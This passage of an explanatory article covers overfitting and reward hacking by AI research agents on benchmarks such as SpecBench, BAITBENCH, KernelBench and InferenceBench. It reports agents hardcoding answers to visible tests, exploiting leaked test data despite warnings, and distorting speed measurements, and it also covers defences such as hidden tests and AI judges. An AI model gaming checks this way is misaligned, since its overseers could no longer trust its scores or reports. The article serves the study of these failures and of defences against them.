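| 50 | 2.2 points |
| 100 | 2.5 points |
| 1,000 | 3.2 points |

Increasing the number of candidates from 50 to 1,000 adds only one point to the excess, while quadrupling the validation set halves it for any number of candidates.

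In practice, candidates differ in quality. If their true accuracies have a standard deviation of τ, the winner's score exceeds the candidates' average by about mₖ × √(τ² + σ²), and a share τ² / (τ² + σ²) of that lead is real. With 50 candidates and both τ and σ equal to one point, the winner scores 3.2 points above average but is only 1.6 points better. Choosing by validation score therefore still helps, even though the winning score is too high. As improvements get smaller late in a run, luck makes up more of each apparent gain.

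Adjusting the scores doesn't necessarily help. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), an AI system repeatedly rewrote the code of AIDE, the Kaggle harness. To guard against lucky high scores, one version lowered a candidate's score according to its distance from the median of the top candidates. The researchers replayed this rule on finished runs and found that it had never changed the agent's choice, because it left the candidates in the same order.

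Overfitting is easiest to see on a task with nothing to learn. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) includes a task in which the features are random numbers and each label is a coin flip, so no classifier can beat 50% on new data. The best of 50 random sets of guesses would score about 75% on the 20 public test rows of the smallest version, but only 50.8% on the 20,000 rows of the largest.

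### The gap alone doesn't prove cheating

A lower score on hidden tests can have several causes, as Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, show with 30 large programming tasks. The agent can see tests of individual features, while the hidden tests combine those features. Zhao and colleagues call the difference between the two pass rates the reward hacking gap, but only some of the failures behind it involve cheating:

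| Program | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed | Main reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent's C compiler | 97% | 0% | stored answers to the visible tests |
| An agent's SQL database | 100% | 35% | features that work alone but not together |
| Claude's C Compiler | 97.8% | 83.3% | acceptance of invalid programs |

The first program is a clear case of reward hacking. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search method kept the version that scored higher on the visible tests. The database is incomplete, and the visible tests were too narrow to reveal what was missing.

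Claude Opus 4.6 wrote Claude's C Compiler under human supervision. Nobody had optimised the compiler against SpecBench's visible tests, so its 14.5-point gap can't come from gaming them. Its developers had used a test suite of valid programs, so they couldn't tell from the results that it also accepted invalid ones.

Showing agents more tests doesn't reliably close the gap. When Zhao and colleagues showed agents tests that combine features, the gap fell from 35 to 9 points on the database task but grew by 25 points on the C compiler task.

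### How often agents hack the reward

Measured rates vary widely, partly because studies count different things:

| Tasks | What counts as reward hacking | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning tasks in *BAITBENCH* | AI judges decide that the final solution relies on an illegitimate gain | 57.1% |
| KernelBench | a GPU kernel is faster in isolation but not in a full training run | 73.8% |
| ALE-Bench | a program improves on public cases but not on the full hidden set | 46.8% |
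| Model servers in *InferenceBench* | an AI judge finds behaviour that the rules forbid | 6.1% |

The figures for KernelBench and ALE-Bench, a set of optimisation problems from programming contests, come from an earlier study that Zhao and colleagues include in their paper. They tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 for 100 steps per task. Their definition includes overfitting without cheating, which is how they describe the ALE-Bench cases. On KernelBench, it also includes a correct kernel that makes no difference to the speed of a whole training run.

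In the same study, after 10 steps of feedback, the share of KernelBench tasks with a measured speedup was 26.4 percentage points higher than the share with a real one. After 100 steps, the difference was 57.8 points. Longer runs found more apparent improvements, but a growing share of them were not real.

*BAITBENCH* tests more directly whether agents take a shortcut when an honest solution is available. In two of its three tasks, the training data overlaps with the public test data but not with the hidden data, so an agent can look up part of an answer on the public test instead of predicting it. Judges found reward hacking in 82.5% and 72.5% of runs on these two tasks, but in only 16.3% on the third, which has random labels.

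Some of this may not be cheating. In half the runs, the prompt asked the agent only to optimise its public score and didn't mention that the solution should work on other data, so using every pattern in the data was reasonable. In the other half, the prompt explicitly warned against such shortcuts, but agents still took one in 54.0% of runs. That figure is stronger evidence of reward hacking than the overall 57.1%.

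The warning lowered the average rate by only 6.2 percentage points, from 60.2%. GPT-5.4's rate fell the most, from 62.2% to 37.8%, while four of the seven agents showed no significant change. Prasad and colleagues also asked agents to judge whether each experiment was valid as they logged it. The rate was 56.3% with this request and 55.6% without it.

Self-review had mixed results in the study by Zhao and colleagues too. When the model checked for reward hacking after each significant improvement, the hacking rate fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on KernelBench but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on ALE-Bench. The review added no new tests, so the model had no extra evidence about which improvements were real.

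Changing the harness may work better. On 38 combinations of a kernel and a training program, Srikanth and colleagues measured reward hacking in 55% of cases with their starting version of AIDE and 32% with the final rewritten version, a drop of about nine cases. The rate was 39% with a version that people had developed over two years, but that is only about three cases more than with the final version, a difference that could easily be chance. The final version's prompts remind the model that its score depends on hidden data, but the researchers couldn't tell which changes lowered the rate.

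### Defences and what they cost

Since instructions are unreliable, benchmarks mostly rely on restricting what agents can see and change:

| Defence | What it guards against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden test | solutions that work only on visible cases | the agent can't learn from the hidden data |
| Separate development and final seeds | tuning to particular random draws | feedback predicts the grade less exactly |
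| Read-only evaluator | changes to the scoring code | the agent can't repair a faulty evaluator |
| Quality threshold | speed gained by making the output worse | a useful solution just below the line gets nothing |
| Transcript review | cheating that the score doesn't reveal | judges take time and make mistakes |
| Limit on model size | gains that come only from a bigger model | methods that need a bigger model can't compete |

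Many benchmarks use read-only evaluators, which agents can't modify. *Frontier-Eng* freezes its simulators, and RSI Bench has agents try to break each task's grader before release, then copies each submission into a clean grading environment (Yi and Gosai). The evaluator in *BAITBENCH* was also read-only, but agents still took shortcuts because of a flaw in the data.

Locking the evaluator can also block a useful repair. One scoring script in the AIDE experiment failed every test case whenever one crashed. A rewritten version of the agent patched the script so that the other cases still counted. The patch was a legitimate improvement, but an agent that can edit the scoring script could also inflate its score.

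### Hidden tests and the number of looks

Hidden data protects against overfitting only while nobody uses it to choose between solutions. Srikanth and colleagues kept a new version of their agent if it scored higher on hidden data, and the best score rose from 0.703 to 0.778 over 99 proposed rewrites. The agents never saw the hidden data while solving tasks, but the selection process used it repeatedly, so some of that rise may be luck. A version that scores higher by chance also becomes the starting point for later rewrites.

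The researchers therefore tested the agents on four other benchmarks. The final version matched or beat the human-built one on all of them, which shows that much of the improvement was real. But on two of them, an earlier version that had scored lower during selection did better than the final one.

*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether improvements carry over to different settings. Its 140 tasks cover 12 areas of machine learning. In each task, an agent tries to improve a single component, such as a training objective or part of a model's architecture. The evaluator then tests the result in at least three settings, which may be different datasets, simulated environments or model sizes. The score is a geometric mean across settings, so an excellent result in one can't fully make up for a failure in another.

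Agents could test their method at most three times before submitting. All five models in the main experiment improved between their first test and their final submission, by 6.7 to 8.4 points on a 100-point scale. Some of this improvement may come from choosing the best of three results. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest final score, 36.0, compared with 42.6 for the best human methods.

For each task, Lyu and colleagues marked one setting in advance as out of distribution, meaning it differs substantially from the others. Agents initially did worse in that setting than in the others, but for most models the gap had narrowed by the final submission. Lyu and colleagues conclude that refinement mostly transfers to such settings, especially for strong models.

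The result was different in another experiment with much longer searches. The researchers gave two search methods feedback from two settings and hid the third. One method was OpenEvolve, and the other retrained the model itself on the feedback. Scores in the visible settings held steady or rose, but performance in the hidden setting fell. These experiments covered only a few tasks and used different models, so they can't isolate the effect of the number of tests. They do fit the pattern on KernelBench, where longer runs also widened the gap.

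### A cheap proxy and a separate final run

*AI4AI-Bench* never lets agents use the final metric. While an agent improves a training algorithm, it sees only a proxy that takes little compute. The evaluator then reruns the agent's code from scratch for up to 12 hours and scores the resulting model on the final metric.

The proxy resembles the final measure more closely in some tasks than in others. In a task about averaging the weights of several image classifiers, the proxy uses 2,000 of the 10,000 final test images. In a task about training a small model to imitate a larger one, the proxy is a set of mathematics problems called MATH-500, while the final score comes from competition problems that the agent can't access. The agent therefore can't access the final measurement, but in some tasks it can access part of the data used for it.

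On a scale where the original algorithm scores 0.1 and a perfect result scores 1, the average over 290 attempts was 0.166. In 124 attempts, the agent did worse than the original algorithm, including 19 that produced no usable model. The benchmark tested 29 combinations of model, harness and reasoning effort, and the published scores show how uneven the results were:

| Task | Relation of proxy to final test | Combinations that beat the original, of 29 |
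|---|---|---|
| Averaging image classifiers | a sample of the same images | 28 |
| Training a model to rate answers | a sample of the same comparisons | 8 |
| Training a small model to imitate a larger one | a different mathematics test | 5 |

A poor proxy may have misled agents on the last task, but some algorithms are also harder to improve than others. Agents did badly on the rating task too, even though its proxy was much closer to the final test.

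The final run can also confirm that a surprising solution is legitimate. One task uses reinforcement learning to train a model to play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. The original algorithm solves 17% of the hidden puzzles, but five combinations reached 100%. Their agents generated puzzles, worked out the best moves and trained the model to imitate those moves. This bypasses the original method, but the rules allow it, and the model can solve new puzzles.

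This protection takes a lot of computing, up to 12 hours to test one idea properly, and it doesn't remove luck entirely. The evaluator scores up to three saved versions of each trained model and keeps the best, which favours lucky results. It scores the original algorithms the same way, so the comparison with them remains fair.

### What a quality threshold misses

*InferenceBench* uses different random seeds for practice and for the final test, so an agent can't score well just by tuning its server to the practice requests. This doesn't stop an agent that has found a way to distort the measurement itself.

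The accuracy threshold doesn't help either, because an accuracy test can't detect that an agent has interfered with the speed measurement. In one run where this happened, the server appeared to generate 118 million tokens per second. It met the accuracy threshold with 122 correct answers out of 500, when at least 121.6 were required. A stricter threshold would have made almost no difference to the overall results. At every threshold tested from 60% to 95%, 117 runs passed both gates, and 116 passed at 97%.

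For this reason, an AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also checks the transcript, server settings and results of every run for forbidden behaviour, such as replacing the model or returning prewritten text. The judge flagged 11 of the 180 runs.

To check the judge, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 review every run. The two agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The percentage of runs on which they agreed would overstate their reliability because flags are rare. Two judges who each flagged 6% of runs at random would agree about 89% of the time. Most disagreements were over runs on the border between aggressive optimisation and cheating.

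People also checked 50 runs and found no false flags and one missed violation. These runs were chosen to cover different scenarios and both verdicts, so one miss in 50 is not an estimate of the miss rate across all 180 runs. Still, the check suggests that undetected cheating had little effect on the main results.

Judges agree less when the rule is hard to apply. The two main judges in *BAITBENCH* had a kappa of 0.87 overall but only 0.52 on the task with random labels, where one flagged 11.7% of runs and the other 21.0%. Agents on that task often read the test labels and used them to compare models, so the judges had to decide whether the final solution depended on those labels or had merely benefited from repeated testing.

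### Limiting the model and the code

An agent can often improve a machine-learning result by making the model bigger, without finding a better method. In tasks where this is possible, *MLS-Bench* counts the trainable parameters in each submission and rejects any model over a fixed limit. Other settings that affect every method, such as the number of training rounds, must stay within set ranges.

Lyu and colleagues removed the limit on model size for computer vision and reinforcement learning tasks. Average performance didn't consistently improve, so the limit wasn't holding most agents back. But some agents submitted oversized models, and a few of these beat the best human method. The limit therefore matters mainly for individual results, where a gain from a bigger model could be mistaken for a discovery.

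The benchmark also restricts which parts of the code an agent may edit. The editable part is just large enough to implement every strong existing method for the task, which Lyu and colleagues check by reproducing those methods within it. When they let agents edit more of the code, performance fell because the agents made changes unrelated to the task. However, the restriction could exclude a new, better method that needs changes elsewhere in the code.
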